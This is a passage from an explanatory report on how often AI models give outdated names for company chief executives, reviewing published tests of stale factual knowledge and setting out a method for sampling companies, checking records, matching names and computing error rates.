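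The models were right 12–51% of the time when they answered in their own words and 53–76% of the time when they chose from a list. Of the answers in their own words, 23–54% were outdated. In 32–45% of cases, depending on the subject area, a model wrote an outdated answer but picked the current one from the list. Nakshatri and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the newer fact but failed to put it first.

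Multiple choice is easier for any kind of fact, though, including the unchanged facts that the study used as controls. On questions about Amazon's services, the later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved by 36 points on both kinds of fact, from 27% to 63% on those that had changed and from 46% to 82% on those that had not. On the disease reports, the improvement was larger for changed facts, at 35 points against 22, but accuracy on unchanged facts had less room to improve. The multiple-choice results are therefore consistent with temporal conflict but do not prove it. Better evidence that old answers compete with new ones is that GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell by about 15 points in two of the three subject areas when the wrong options were answers that had once been correct.

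A test of more recent models gives a clearer result. On 1 July 2025 Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, so thousands of places changed province. Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, found that 20 of 67 models, among them GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, usually named the right new province when the question mentioned the reform. When a plain question asked about an old address, 14 of the 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of their answers, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so about half the time. Adding "as of" and a recent month to the question brought six models to 100%.

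An old address may lead a model to answer in old terms, because it names a district that no longer exists. When Phan and Nguyen used a ward's new name instead, Claude Opus 5.5 mostly gave the new province first, but a DeepSeek model still gave the old one for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform. A question about a company's chief executive contains no outdated wording, so it is more like the test with new names. Phan and Nguyen did not measure the models' training text either, and they suggest the abundance of older text only as a possible cause.

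Where the date appears also affects the answer. Phan and Nguyen put the current date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the conversation. With the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68–100% of their answers. Putting the date in the question worked better, and with reasoning switched on, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. If the same pattern holds for executives, a chatbot that receives today's date only in its system prompt may still name the former chief executive, while the same model may name the successor when a user types "as of December 2026" in the question.

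## How often do models give outdated names, and for which companies?

The formula 1 − exp(−*rt*) estimates the share of names that go out of date after a model's cutoff, and temporal conflicts should cause some outdated answers that it misses. Checking the estimate would require asking current models who runs several hundred companies and comparing the answers with dated records. Nobody appears to have published such a test in 2026. The nearest tests either mix executives with politicians and footballers or count outdated answers together with other errors. They still give a rough idea of how common outdated answers are, and better evidence of which companies models know least about.

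### The first scores against live records

In *DyKnow*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2024) asked 24 models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, about 130 facts. Of these, 78 were about heads of state and government in 47 countries, 28 about the teams of well-known athletes, and only 24 about the leaders of 23 organisations. The organisations were the 20 companies with the highest revenue and five others chosen for their influence, excluding those with gaps in their Wikidata records.

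Earlier tests used a fixed answer key, which goes out of date just as a model does. Mousavi and colleagues instead fetched the current answer and every earlier one, with dates, from Wikidata when they scored the models. When asked for Cristiano Ronaldo's current club, a model was correct if it named Al-Nassr, his club at the time, and outdated if it named Juventus, where he played from 2018 to 2021. They labelled unmatched answers, such as the Los Angeles Lakers basketball team, "irrelevant".

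They asked about each fact in three wordings, always in the present tense and without a date. Under the lenient rule used for their main scores, a fact counts as correct if any of the three answers is correct, and as outdated if none is correct but at least one is outdated. They also scored the three wordings separately and averaged the results, which is stricter. The table shows both sets of scores for six of the models, judged against Wikidata as of 18 December 2023.

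| Model | Correct, lenient | Outdated, lenient | Correct, average | Outdated, average | Same answer to all three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 26% | 42% | 15% | 24% | 11% |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 42% | 47% | 22% | 32% | 9% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5, 2022) | 57% | 35% | 56% | 35% | 98% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 80% | 13% | 77% | 15% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B, base model (2024) | 57% | 36% | 37% | 34% | 25% |
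| Llama 3 8B, chat version (2024) | 76% | 14% | 69% | 17% | 84% |

The lenient rule helps inconsistent models most. It raised GPT-3's score from 22% to 42%, but GPT-4's only from 77% to 80%. If a model is right with probability *p* on each wording, and its three answers are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − (1 − *p*)³. Using the lower scores as *p*, this gives 53% for GPT-3, not far above the 42% it scored. It gives 99% for GPT-4, which scored only 80% because it almost always repeated the same answer.

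Under the lenient rule, 36% of the Llama 3 base model's answers were outdated, against 14% for the chat version, which is the same model with further training as an assistant. This gap is larger than one would expect. It may be because the researchers told the chat models to answer with the name only, or because the further training included newer text. Either way, a base model's score is a poor guide to how often the product built from it gives outdated names.

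According to Wikidata, a considerable share of GPT-2's answers dated from before 2009. Answers from OpenELM 1.1B, a small model that Apple released in 2024, clustered between 2012 and 2016. A model may therefore name someone from several terms back rather than the previous office-holder.

The newest of these models dates from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of how GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would perform, but they allow a rough check of the formula. OpenAI gave September 2021 as ChatGPT's cutoff and April 2023 as GPT-4's. At 11.8% a year, the formula predicts that 23% of ChatGPT's names and 7% of GPT-4's would be outdated by the scoring date. The measured shares were higher, at 35% and 13%. Models may also miss changes from before their cutoffs, or athletes and politicians may change posts more often than chief executives do.

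The scores combine all 130 facts, so they give little information about company leaders. GPT-4's 13% is about 17 outdated facts, and in principle anywhere from none to all of them could be among the 24 about organisations. The 23 organisations are among the most written about in the world, so results for them would probably overstate how much a model knows about ordinary companies. Some of the "outdated" labels are also wrong, as the comparison with human judges mentioned earlier showed.

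### Fifteen assistants in July 2026

Search Engine World's *AI Invented Zero Changes and Missed 242 Real Ones* reports a more recent test of products that people use. The test put 50 questions to 15 assistants in early July 2026, in German and in English, with each product's default settings. Those settings allowed web search in at least some of the products, so the results measure what users see rather than stored knowledge alone.

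For 44 of the questions, the right answer had changed recently. Twelve of these were about people and offices, ten about rules and laws, six about prices and official amounts, six about discontinued things, five about new things and five about one-off events. The other six were control questions about facts that had not changed, to test whether an assistant would invent a change. One was about the German broadcasting fee, which is still €18.36 a month, although an official commission had recommended €18.94 and the German press had widely discussed that figure. Another was about the president of Germany, who is still Frank-Walter Steinmeier.

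The 15 assistants gave 242 outdated or wrong answers to questions about facts that had changed, and none of their 195 answers to control questions was wrong. Search Engine World reports an error rate of 16%, which it gets by dividing 242 by all 1,500 answers. That total includes the control questions, which account for 12 of each assistant's 100 answers. Without them, 1,320 answers remain, and the error rate is 18%.

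| Assistant | Outdated or wrong, out of 100 answers | Share of the 88 answers about changed facts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 0% |
| Meta AI, DeepSeek | 3 each | 3% |
| Grok, Kimi, Manus | 7 each | 8% |
| ChatGPT | 8 | 9% |
| Qwen | 10 | 11% |
| Gemini | 16 | 18% |
| Google AI Mode | 20 | 23% |
| Perplexity, Sakana | 21 each | 24% |
| Mistral | 30 | 34% |
| ERNIE | 37 | 42% |
| Copilot | 52 | 59% |

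Many of the errors were clearly outdated. Mistral gave €49 as the 2026 price of Germany's monthly public transport ticket, which was the 2024 price. Qwen described the iPhone 16 as Apple's current model as of July 2026, ten months after the iPhone 17 came out. Other errors did not match a recent value. For example, Perplexity gave a German tax allowance of €12,816, which was not the figure for 2025 or 2026. The count of 242 includes both kinds of error. Answers could also differ by language. ChatGPT gave the current tax rate on restaurant meals when answering in German, but the old rate when answering in English.

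The Search Engine World article bases its counts on what each assistant displayed and calls them "directional, not lab-grade". The way answers were scored could easily account for the gap between 7 and 10, but not the gap between 0 and 52. The absence of invented changes is good news, but it rests on only six questions. The site is for search marketers, who have a commercial interest in the finding that recent changes need a publicity campaign, and the article also advises companies on where to spend their budgets for influencing AI answers.

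The scoreboard does not separate the 12 questions about people and offices from the other 32, so it gives no error rate for executives. If assistants missed new chief executives as often as they missed the other changes (18%), they would give outdated or wrong names for about 11 of the 59 appointments at the 500 large American companies in 2025. That is 2% of the 500 companies, compared with the 11% the formula gives for a model with search off a year after its cutoff. Copilot's error rate would mean wrong names at about 35 companies, and Claude's would mean none. The difference probably depends a lot on how reliably each product searches, although Copilot visibly searched the web and still did worst.

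The ranking reflects one week in July, and the article names no model versions. Several of the models behind these assistants have probably changed since then. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released new ones, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. By November, researchers were using GPT-6.2 Sol, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 in studies such as *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026).

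In a larger assessment, journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. They found major accuracy problems in 20% of the answers, but that figure includes invented details as well as outdated information. In one example, ChatGPT named Francis as the current Pope several months after his death, according to Deccan Herald's *AI assistants make widespread errors about the news, new research shows*.

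### Accuracy by market

The best evidence on which companies models know comes from *When RAG Fails to Equalize* (Havaldar and Santus, 2026), a study by two researchers at Bloomberg, the financial data company. They tested six models on 2,135 listed companies from 15 stock indices, including those of the United States, Japan, Germany, India, Brazil and Ghana. In January 2026, they took up to four facts about each company from its Wikipedia page: industry, founding year, headquarters and key people. "Key people" is Wikipedia's heading for a company's leaders, usually the chair or chief executive.

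They turned each fact into two multiple-choice questions, one asking for the fact given the company and the other asking for the company given the fact. Each question had one right answer and three wrong ones, which a program drew from companies with similar descriptions. Random guessing would therefore score 25%.

The models first answered without any document, and all six did better on companies in large, English-speaking markets than on those in smaller markets with less coverage. Havaldar and Santus grouped the markets by each model's accuracy on each kind of fact. For key people, Claude Sonnet 4 scored about 25% in its weakest group, no better than guessing, and about 84% in its strongest. GPT-5 mini ranged from 46% to 82%.

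A simple correction for guessing makes the difference clearer. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, its accuracy is

*a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4

so *k* = (*a* − 0.25)/0.75. By this estimate GPT-5 mini knew the key people of about 28% of the companies in its weakest markets and 76% in its strongest. For Claude Sonnet 4 the figures are zero and 79%. A model that can rule out one or two wrong options will guess better than this, so the true shares may be lower.

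Havaldar and Santus also divided the companies in each index into five groups by revenue and found that accuracy rose with size overall. The S&P 500 was the only index where it rose at every step from the smallest group to the largest. The differences between markets remained even after they controlled for size, so a large company in a small market is still at a disadvantage.

### What a document changed

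Havaldar and Santus then repeated the questions with a paragraph of text before each one. The first version used the opening paragraph of the company's own Wikipedia article. The second used the opening paragraph about another company, with the name changed to that of the company in question. One such paragraph, really about Johnson & Johnson, describes Apple as a pharmaceutical company headquartered in New Brunswick, New Jersey. The third used the other company's paragraph with its real name left in, so the text was true but irrelevant.

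The table gives the results for key people. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest figure among the groups of markets. The last two columns show the share of a model's previously correct answers that became wrong.

| Model | Accuracy, no document | Accuracy, correct paragraph | Correct answers lost, misleading paragraph | Correct answers lost, irrelevant paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58–98% | 77–98% | 32–50% | 1–20% |
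| GPT-5 mini | 46–82% | 65–93% | 21–48% | 5–28% |
| GPT-5 nano | 38–79% | 28–94% | 19–38% | 7–27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25–84% | 30–95% | 15–66% | 44–75% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38–77% | 50–94% | 28–45% | 10–42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23–65% | 27–86% | 27–49% | 24–59% |

Giving models the correct paragraph improved accuracy overall but did not close the gap between markets. Havaldar and Santus conclude that documents help most where a model already knows the subject well. For key people, however, that conclusion is based on few questions. An opening paragraph seldom names an executive, so they dropped every question whose correct answer included a surname missing from the paragraph. This removed 86% of the key-people questions, including all those about Ghanaian companies and 93% of those about Japanese ones, and left perhaps 450 across all 15 markets.

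Some of the low scores are also hard to believe. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right surname only 30% of the time in its weakest markets, and the right founding year only 21% of the time in its weakest markets, even though the answer was in the text it was given. Copying a name or a year from one paragraph is easy for a model of that kind, so a fault in the questions or the scoring may be partly responsible. It is also odd that GPT-5's overall accuracy without a document was 73–78%, well below GPT-5 mini's 89%. Havaldar and Santus could not explain this, and GPT-5 generally did better than GPT-5 mini in their detailed results for individual facts.

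The misleading paragraph hurt answers about the other facts more than answers about key people. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, lost 86–95% of its correct answers about industries. Key people were probably less affected because most misleading paragraphs named no executive, so they did not contradict the correct name. Even so, models lost many correct names. A model may have linked the description to Johnson & Johnson, for example, and picked its chief executive from the list.

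### Why the Bloomberg scores do not count outdated names

Havaldar and Santus scored every answer as right or wrong, so naming a former chief executive would count the same as naming someone unconnected to the company. A former chief executive would rarely be an option, though, because the wrong options came from other companies. If someone ran the test on Home Depot today, the options might be Richard McPhail and the heads of three other retailers. A model that knew only Ted Decker as chief executive could still pick McPhail, because it knew him as Home Depot's chief financial officer. Asked the same question without a list of options, it would answer "Decker".

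The multiple-choice scores therefore probably overstate how many current names a model would give in conversation. The models Nakshatri and colleagues tested also did much better with a list than without one. Wikipedia's key people can also include founders and long-serving chairs, whose names go out of date slowly. Some errors that look like ignorance may instead occur because the model is out of date. Wikipedia's January 2026 pages would include leaders appointed after the models' cutoffs, and a model can only guess a name it has never seen.

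All six models are now several generations old. The market gap may have narrowed in their successors, but nobody has repeated the test on them.

### Larger companies get more right answers and more wrong ones

Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested the same pattern on a much larger scale, using revenue. In *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, they asked models 197,011 questions of the form "What was the revenue of this company in this financial year?", covering 17,621 companies listed in the United States and every year from 1980 to 2022. They counted an answer as a success if it was within 10% of the true figure and as a made-up figure if it was further off. They recorded a third outcome when the model gave no number.

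The models did much better on recent years. Llama-3-70B was right for 54% of companies for 2017 but only 6% for 1995. The researchers suspect that the growth of online company filings from the mid-1990s explains part of this. The pattern also held for the 430 companies listed in all 43 years, so changes in which companies were on the market don't explain it.

Accuracy fell again for the most recent years, with all the models doing worse on 2021 and 2022 than on 2018 to 2020. Shah and colleagues don't explain the drop, but it fits the earlier account of effective cutoffs. Companies reported their 2022 revenue in early 2023, and GPT-4o's training text ended around September of that year, so it contained only a few months of writing about those results.

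To measure the effect of size, the researchers used logistic regression, which relates the odds of a correct answer to a company's stock-market value:

ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = *α* + *β* × log₁₀(market value) + an adjustment for the year

Here *p* is the probability of a correct answer. For Llama-3-70B, *β* was 1.01, so the odds of a correct answer are e^1.01, or about 2.7, times as high for a company worth ten times as much. If the model answers correctly for 20% of companies worth $1 billion (odds of 0.25), it would do so for about 41% of those worth $10 billion and 65% of those worth $100 billion. The same tenfold increase in value multiplied the odds by 2.5 for GPT-4o and 3.6 for GPT-4o mini.

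Made-up figures also became more common as company size increased. A tenfold increase in market value multiplied the odds of a wrong figure by 1.1 for GPT-4o, 1.2 for Llama-3-70B and 1.7 for GPT-4o mini. Right and wrong answers can both become more common with size because the models tended to give no figure for small companies but nearly always gave one for large companies, whether or not it was correct.

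If executive names follow the same pattern, outdated names should make up a larger share of errors at large, well-known companies. A model would have learned who once ran such a company and would give that name. For a small company in a thinly covered market, it would more often give no name or an unmatched one. This difference would matter for choosing a remedy, but Shah and colleagues did not test it. Revenue is also an imperfect stand-in for a chief executive's name, because a company's 2017 revenue does not change, apart from occasional restatements, so a wrong answer about it is not an outdated one.

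Because of the 10% tolerance, the test can also miss errors that resemble outdated answers. Apple's revenue was $365.8 billion in 2021 and $394.3 billion in 2022, so a model that gave the 2021 figure for 2022 would be about 7% off and still be marked correct.

### The nearest thing to a score for executives

The closest published result for chief executives alone comes from *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, which covered 208 handovers. It compared models' scores for two supplied names rather than asking a chatbot for one. With a sample this small, a model that showed a temporal conflict on 10% of the handovers could have an underlying rate of about 6% to 14%.

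Hossain, Saha and colleagues also combined chief executives with company chairs. Across all records, including those for which the model may never have learned the newer name, they found temporal conflicts in 2.6% of these handovers for the smallest model and 7.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. Sport had the highest rate in the Mistral and Llama models, although the researchers say that politics ranked first in all four models, followed by company leadership and then sport. Llama's rates were 7.2% for politics, 7.3% for company leadership and 7.6% for sport, so it was about as prone to conflicts about company leaders as about prime ministers or football coaches. The records had passed only automatic checks against Wikidata, and the researchers had not finished checking a sample by hand.

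Elbadry and colleagues separate outdated answers from unmatched ones, but none of the 3,511 questions in their main set is about a chief executive. The six models they tested have cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024, all more than a year before John Furner's appointment at Walmart.

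## How do you test a model on executive names?

To measure how often a model names former chief executives, a tester can ask it to name the chief executives of a few hundred companies and compare each answer with a dated record. Writing the questions takes minutes. Most of the work is choosing the companies and establishing who held each post on the day the model answered.

### Choosing the companies

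A random sample would consist mostly of companies whose chief executive hasn't changed since the model's cutoff. At the 2025 rate of turnover, about 33 companies in the Standard and Poor's 500 will have changed chief executive since GPT-6 Astra's cutoff, so a random sample of 100 would include only six or seven of them. Sampling separately from three groups gives the tester enough companies of each kind.

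The post-cutoff group contains companies whose chief executive changed after the model's training text ended. With search off, the model should fail on nearly all of them, except where the company announced the appointment before the cutoff. If it names many of the new chief executives, either the training text runs past the stated cutoff or the product is searching without the tester's knowledge.

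The pre-cutoff group contains companies that changed chief executive in the four years before the cutoff and have not done so since. The training text probably included both names, so outdated answers in this group suggest temporal conflicts. Four years is a rough choice. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, the three larger models showed the most conflicts for handovers in 2020 and 2021, roughly two to four years before their training text ended.

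The control group contains companies whose chief executive has been in office for longer than that. It shows whether the model reports changes that never happened, and a wrong answer in this group suggests that the model learned little about the company.

Whether a company belongs in the pre-cutoff or post-cutoff group depends on the model. Walmart is post-cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but pre-cutoff for GPT-6 Astra, so a tester comparing the two has to sort the companies once for each model. Handovers in the last few months before a stated cutoff fit neither group well because the effective cutoff may be earlier, so it is safer to count them separately.

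### Finding out who held the post, and when

For American companies, the best record of an executive change is usually the Form 8-K filed under Item 5.02. The company must file it within four business days of the event it has to report, such as a chief executive giving notice of retirement, so the filing can appear months before the handover. For an appointment, the company may delay the filing until it announces the news publicly.

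A filing can also come after the change it reports. If the four business days ran from Home Depot's announcement on Tuesday 17 November, they ended on Monday 23 November, the day Richard McPhail took over. If he had started on the day of the announcement, he could have been in office for six days before the filing was due.

Item 5.02 also covers directors, finance chiefs and some pay arrangements, so many of these filings do not report a new chief executive. The tester reads each one for a name, a title and an effective date. Most foreign companies do not file Form 8-K, so the closest equivalent is the company's own announcement.

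Wikidata is easier to search in bulk. It stores chief executives under property P169, and editors can add a start date (P580) and an end date (P582) to each one. The following query, written in the database language SPARQL, lists everyone editors have entered as chief executive of Walmart.

```
SELECT ?ceoLabel ?start ?end WHERE {
  wd:Q483551 p:P169 ?term .             # each recorded term at Walmart
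  ?term ps:P169 ?ceo .                  # the person who served it
  OPTIONAL { ?term pq:P580 ?start . }   # start date, if there is one
  OPTIONAL { ?term pq:P582 ?end . }     # end date, if there is one
  SERVICE wikibase:label { bd:serviceParam wikibase:language "en" . }
}
ORDER BY ?start
```

To look up another company, the tester replaces Q483551, Walmart's number. Without the two OPTIONAL lines, the query would silently drop people with missing dates. A shorter form of the property, wdt:P169, returns names without dates. If an editor has marked one entry as preferred, this form returns only that entry, and the tester loses the earlier names needed to recognise an outdated answer. The right answer on a given day is the person whose term started on or before that day and had not yet ended.

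Wikidata's volunteers may take years to enter a change. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates the size of models from their factual knowledge, using 1,400 questions, 557 of them drawn from Wikidata. Li checked the harder Wikidata questions against Wikipedia and primary sources and found that about 75% of those on headquarters had outdated answers. For example, Wikidata still placed the streaming device maker Roku in Los Gatos, although the company had moved to San Jose in 2019. Founding years, which don't change, were right about 95% of the time.

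The 75% comes from questions chosen to be obscure, and the audit did not cover P169. Editors probably correct the chief executive of a famous company sooner than the headquarters of a minor one, but a tester should check a sample before assuming so. Li also traced some errors to the software that built the questions. For the George Eastman Museum, the software read the wrong date field and gave the founding year as 1905, although Wikidata had the right year, 1947. A tester could make a similar mistake by taking the date of an announcement for the effective date.

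An outdated record distorts a score in both directions, because the model loses a point for the current name and gains one for the old name. Suppose a model is right about a share *a* of companies and names the previous chief executive for the rest, while a share *e* of the records also still name the previous one. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the measured score is

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = *e* + *a*(1 − 2*e*)

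| Records out of date | Score of a model that is right 90% of the time | Score of a model that is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 40% |
| 10% | 82% | 42% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 30% | 55% |

With a tenth of the records out of date, the measured gap between the models shrinks from 50 points to 40. With records as bad as those in the headquarters audit, the worse model scores higher. In practice, records and models probably miss the same little-reported handovers, which would inflate an out-of-date model's score further.

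A tester can reasonably take the history of each post from Wikidata and the current name from a filing or company announcement. If the tester corrects a date, the company may have to move to a different group.

### Cases where the name alone is not enough

Several recent cases show why a record needs titles and effective dates as well as names.

| Company | What happened | Right answer on 5 December 2026 |
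|---|---|---|
| ManpowerGroup (staffing) | named a chief executive who starts on 1 January 2027 | the outgoing chief executive |
| Adobe (software) | a new chief executive started on 1 December 2026 | the new chief executive |
| CVC (private equity) | plans to have co-chief executives from 2028 | the present chief executive |
| Home Depot (retail) | reported Ted Decker's leave of absence in August; McPhail started on 23 November | Richard McPhail |

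With search on, a model may find ManpowerGroup's announcement and name the successor before the change takes effect on 1 January. That answer is wrong, but it is neither outdated nor made up, so it should have its own label, such as "premature". A scoring program that checks answers against only past and present chief executives would class it as unmatched. The record should therefore include announced successors and the dates they take over, which also allows it to be used for tests before and after the change.

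Adobe poses the reverse problem, because four days after the handover most web pages about it still describe the previous chief executive, and Wikidata may too. If a test ran from 30 November to 2 December, the right answer for Adobe would change partway through, so the program needs to save the time of every reply.

CVC's plan to have joint chief executives in 2028 should not affect the record until it takes effect, since the company could still change it. After that, the question will have two correct answers, and the tester will have to decide in advance whether naming one is enough, though it is simpler to exclude companies with joint chief executives.

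A chief executive on a leave of absence still holds the title, so the correct answer for Home Depot in September 2026 was still Ted Decker, regardless of who was running the company day to day. But Home Depot filed a Form 8-K about the leave, and a program that treated every Item 5.02 filing as a change of chief executive would have wrongly recorded one in August. If a company formally names an interim chief executive, it is reasonable to count that person as the correct answer.

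The role of chair causes similar confusion. In the spring of 2026, Decker was Home Depot's chair, president and chief executive, so questions about the three roles had the same answer. Decker is now only the chair, Ann-Marie Campbell is president and McPhail is chief executive. A question such as "Who heads Home Depot?" is therefore too vague to score.

A model can name the right executive by mistake if it confuses a parent company with its subsidiary. John Furner was chief executive of Walmart U.S., Walmart's American division, before he took over the whole company. A model whose training text ended in August 2025 might confuse the two and name him as head of Walmart. That answer was wrong in 2025 but has been correct since 1 February 2026, even though the training text ended before the handover.

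### Asking the question

The main score should come from a plain question in the present tense, such as "Who is the chief executive of Walmart?", because people usually ask it that way. The tester can then change one thing at a time.

| Variant | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Current date in the question | As of December 2026, who is the chief executive of Walmart? | whether the model can produce the newer name but does not do so by default |
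| Past date in the question | Who was the chief executive of Walmart in June 2025? | whether the model has learned the order of the terms |
| Paraphrase | Name Walmart's current CEO. | whether the answer depends on the wording |
| Another language | Wer ist der Vorstandsvorsitzende von Walmart? | whether users in other languages get the same name |

If you ask each question in several paraphrases, the fairest score is the average over all of them. DyKnow's lenient rule, which counted a question as correct if at least one of three answers was right, nearly doubled GPT-3's score.

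Translated questions need careful checking because job titles do not correspond word for word. The German "Vorstandsvorsitzender" literally means the chair of the management board, but it is the chief executive's title. The "Aufsichtsratsvorsitzender" chairs the supervisory board, which is a different job. A careless translation of "chairman of the board" can therefore produce a question about the wrong person.

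The tester should run the whole test once with search off and once with search on, and report the two scores separately. Some chat products do not let users switch search off, but developers can usually reach the same model through a programming interface, where search is an optional tool. For the run with search on, it helps to record whether the model searched each time.

Testers also need to decide whether to put today's date in the system prompt. Chat products usually include it, but a program that calls the model directly includes it only if the tester adds it. In Phan and Nguyen's test on Vietnamese provinces, a date in the system prompt had much less effect than a date in the question. A tester who wants to know what users see should include the date in the system prompt, and one who wants to measure stored knowledge alone should leave it out. The published result should state whether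 the date was included.

Testing every combination of three wordings and two languages, with and without a date and with search on and off, takes 24 questions per company, or 5,592 for a list of 233. Changing one thing at a time takes only seven questions per company, or 1,631 in total: the main question, a dated version, two paraphrases, one translation, one with the date in the system prompt and one with search on. Because some software picks words partly at random, repeating the main question a few times shows how much of the variation is due to chance.

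Asking for "the name only, or 'unknown'" makes replies much easier to score, but it removes caveats that a real user would see, such as "as of my last update". Collecting a second set of replies without this instruction would show how often the model gives such caveats.

### Matching the names

A program must next decide whether the name in the answer matches the one in the record. Elbadry and colleagues first convert both to lower case and remove punctuation. Their program then compares the full names, then the significant words, ignoring titles, then the surname alone, and finally a single word, stopping at the first match. If an answer fits more than one person, the program counts it as no match. For example, if a founder called Anna Holt has handed over to her son Peter Holt, the answer "Holt" would count as no match.

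Looser rules cause the opposite error. *PAT-Questions* (Meem, Rashid and colleagues, 2024), a test of questions whose answers change over time, counted a reply as correct if it contained the recorded name or the recorded name contained the reply. Under that rule, "Richard McPhail, who replaced Ted Decker" would match both the current chief executive and the former one. But the test handled nicknames well by attaching every alias that Wikidata lists to each answer, so that "Man United" could match "Manchester United F.C."

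Accents also complicate name matching. A program that removes the dots from "Höttges" produces "Hottges", but the name is also commonly written "Hoettges" when "ö" is avoided, so the alias list should contain both.

The company's name needs the same care, because a search for it on Wikidata may return several entries. *Using Large Language Models for Knowledge Engineering (LLMKE)* (Zhang, Reklos and colleagues, 2023) linked answers from OpenAI models to Wikidata entries. The simplest method took the first search result, which was often wrong. Choosing among the results with a few rules, or with another model, raised GPT-4's score for plain questions from 0.632 to 0.661 on a scale from 0 to 1. One company in the data, Robert Bosch LLC, has nearly the same name as its German parent, Robert Bosch. A tester with a few hundred companies can avoid the problem by choosing each entry by hand.

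Reading every unmatched answer is also worthwhile, because a test of 100 companies may produce only a dozen and most clerical failures are easy to spot.

### Five kinds of answer

Elbadry and colleagues sort answers by whether the fact has changed since the model's cutoff and by when the person named was in office. The examples below are possible replies from GPT-6 Astra to a question asked on 5 December 2026.

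| State | Drift since the cutoff? | Person named | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | no | the current holder | John Furner, for Walmart |
| Anachronism | no | someone who left before the cutoff | Doug McMillon, for Walmart |
| Stale recall | yes | someone who left before the cutoff | Craig Menear, for Home Depot |
| Obsolete-current | yes | the holder at the cutoff | Ted Decker, for Home Depot |
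| Confabulation | yes | nobody in the recorded history | Ann-Marie Campbell, for Home Depot |

Anachronism, stale recall and obsolete-current answers are all outdated, but for different reasons. An obsolete-current answer was correct when the model's training text ended, so only newer information can fix it. With an anachronism, the newer name was available before the cutoff, but the model either failed to learn it or learned it but still gave the old one. Asking again with a date in the question can help distinguish these two explanations. Stale recall combines both problems, leaving the model at least two chief executives behind.

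That last error is common in older, smaller models. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave 190 stale-recall answers and 165 obsolete-current ones, so its outdated names for drifted facts were more often people who had already left by its cutoff.

The five states leave out many possible answers. A model can be right about a fact that has drifted, perhaps by a lucky guess or because it knew of an announced successor. It can also give an unmatched answer about a fact that has not changed. Answers of this second kind were the largest category for every model in the study, making up 1,611 of Llama-2-7B-Chat's 3,511 answers and 2,682 of Qwen-2.5-7B's. Elbadry and colleagues did not analyse them separately because they were studying drift, but a test of executive names should count them. They are likely to be the main kind of error in the control group.

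### From counts to a rate

Suppose that a model gives 18 outdated answers for the 100 companies in the pre-cutoff group. The rate in this sample is 18%, but another 100 companies would give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, is

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

Here *p* is the rate of outdated answers in the sample, *n* is the number of companies, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.18 and *n* = 100, the interval is about 12–27%. If many testers drew their own samples and calculated this interval, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. With 72 outdated answers from 400 companies, the rate is still 18%, but the interval narrows to about 15–22%.

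The simpler formula in many textbooks, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), works badly for small counts. If none of a model's answers about 100 control companies contains an invented change, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval is 0% to 3.7%, which better reflects the uncertainty that remains after 100 questions.

Here *n* must be the number of companies, not the number of replies. Three paraphrases of the question about Walmart usually get the same name, so 300 replies about 100 companies give much less information than one reply about each of 300 companies.

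A tester also needs to weight the groups to calculate a rate for a whole index. At the 2025 rate of turnover, an index of 500 companies would have about 33 in the post-cutoff group, 176 in the pre-cutoff group and 291 controls. For example, a tester might ask about all 33 companies in the post-cutoff group and sample 100 from each of the other two.

| Group | Companies in the index | Companies tested | Outdated answers | Estimate for the index |
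|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-cutoff | 33 | 33 | 30 | 30 |
| Pre-cutoff | 176 | 100 | 18 | 32 |
| Control | 291 | 100 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 500 | 233 | 49 | 65 |

The model would give outdated answers for an estimated 65 of the 500 companies in the index, or 13%. Dividing the 49 outdated answers by the 233 companies tested gives 21%, which is too high for the index because the test deliberately includes a larger share of companies that changed chief executive.

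McNemar's test compares two models on the same companies by looking only at those where one model's answer is outdated and the other's isn't. Suppose a second model gives 10 outdated answers for the same 100 pre-cutoff companies, and the first model is also outdated on 8 of those 10. Then only the first model is outdated on 10 other companies, and only the second on 2. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would happen by chance about 4% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that the second model is better, even though its interval of about 6–17% overlaps with the first model's 12–27%.

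None of these calculations allows for errors in the records. If 5 of the 100 pre-cutoff records are wrong, the count of 18 could be off by as many as 5 in either direction, even if the interval is narrow.

### Answer keys go out of date too

An answer key is a fixed list of names, so it goes out of date as fast as a model does. By the formula 1 − exp(−*rt*), a key for the 500 large companies would contain about 56 outdated names after a year. If the key dates from the day the training text ended, it marks as correct every answer that was right on that day but is now outdated, so the test doesn't detect the problem.

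Public tests have aged in just this way. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benchmarks Age*, examined five widely used sets of factual questions. They picked out the questions whose answers can change, looked up the current answers on the web, and measured the share for which the published key was out of date:

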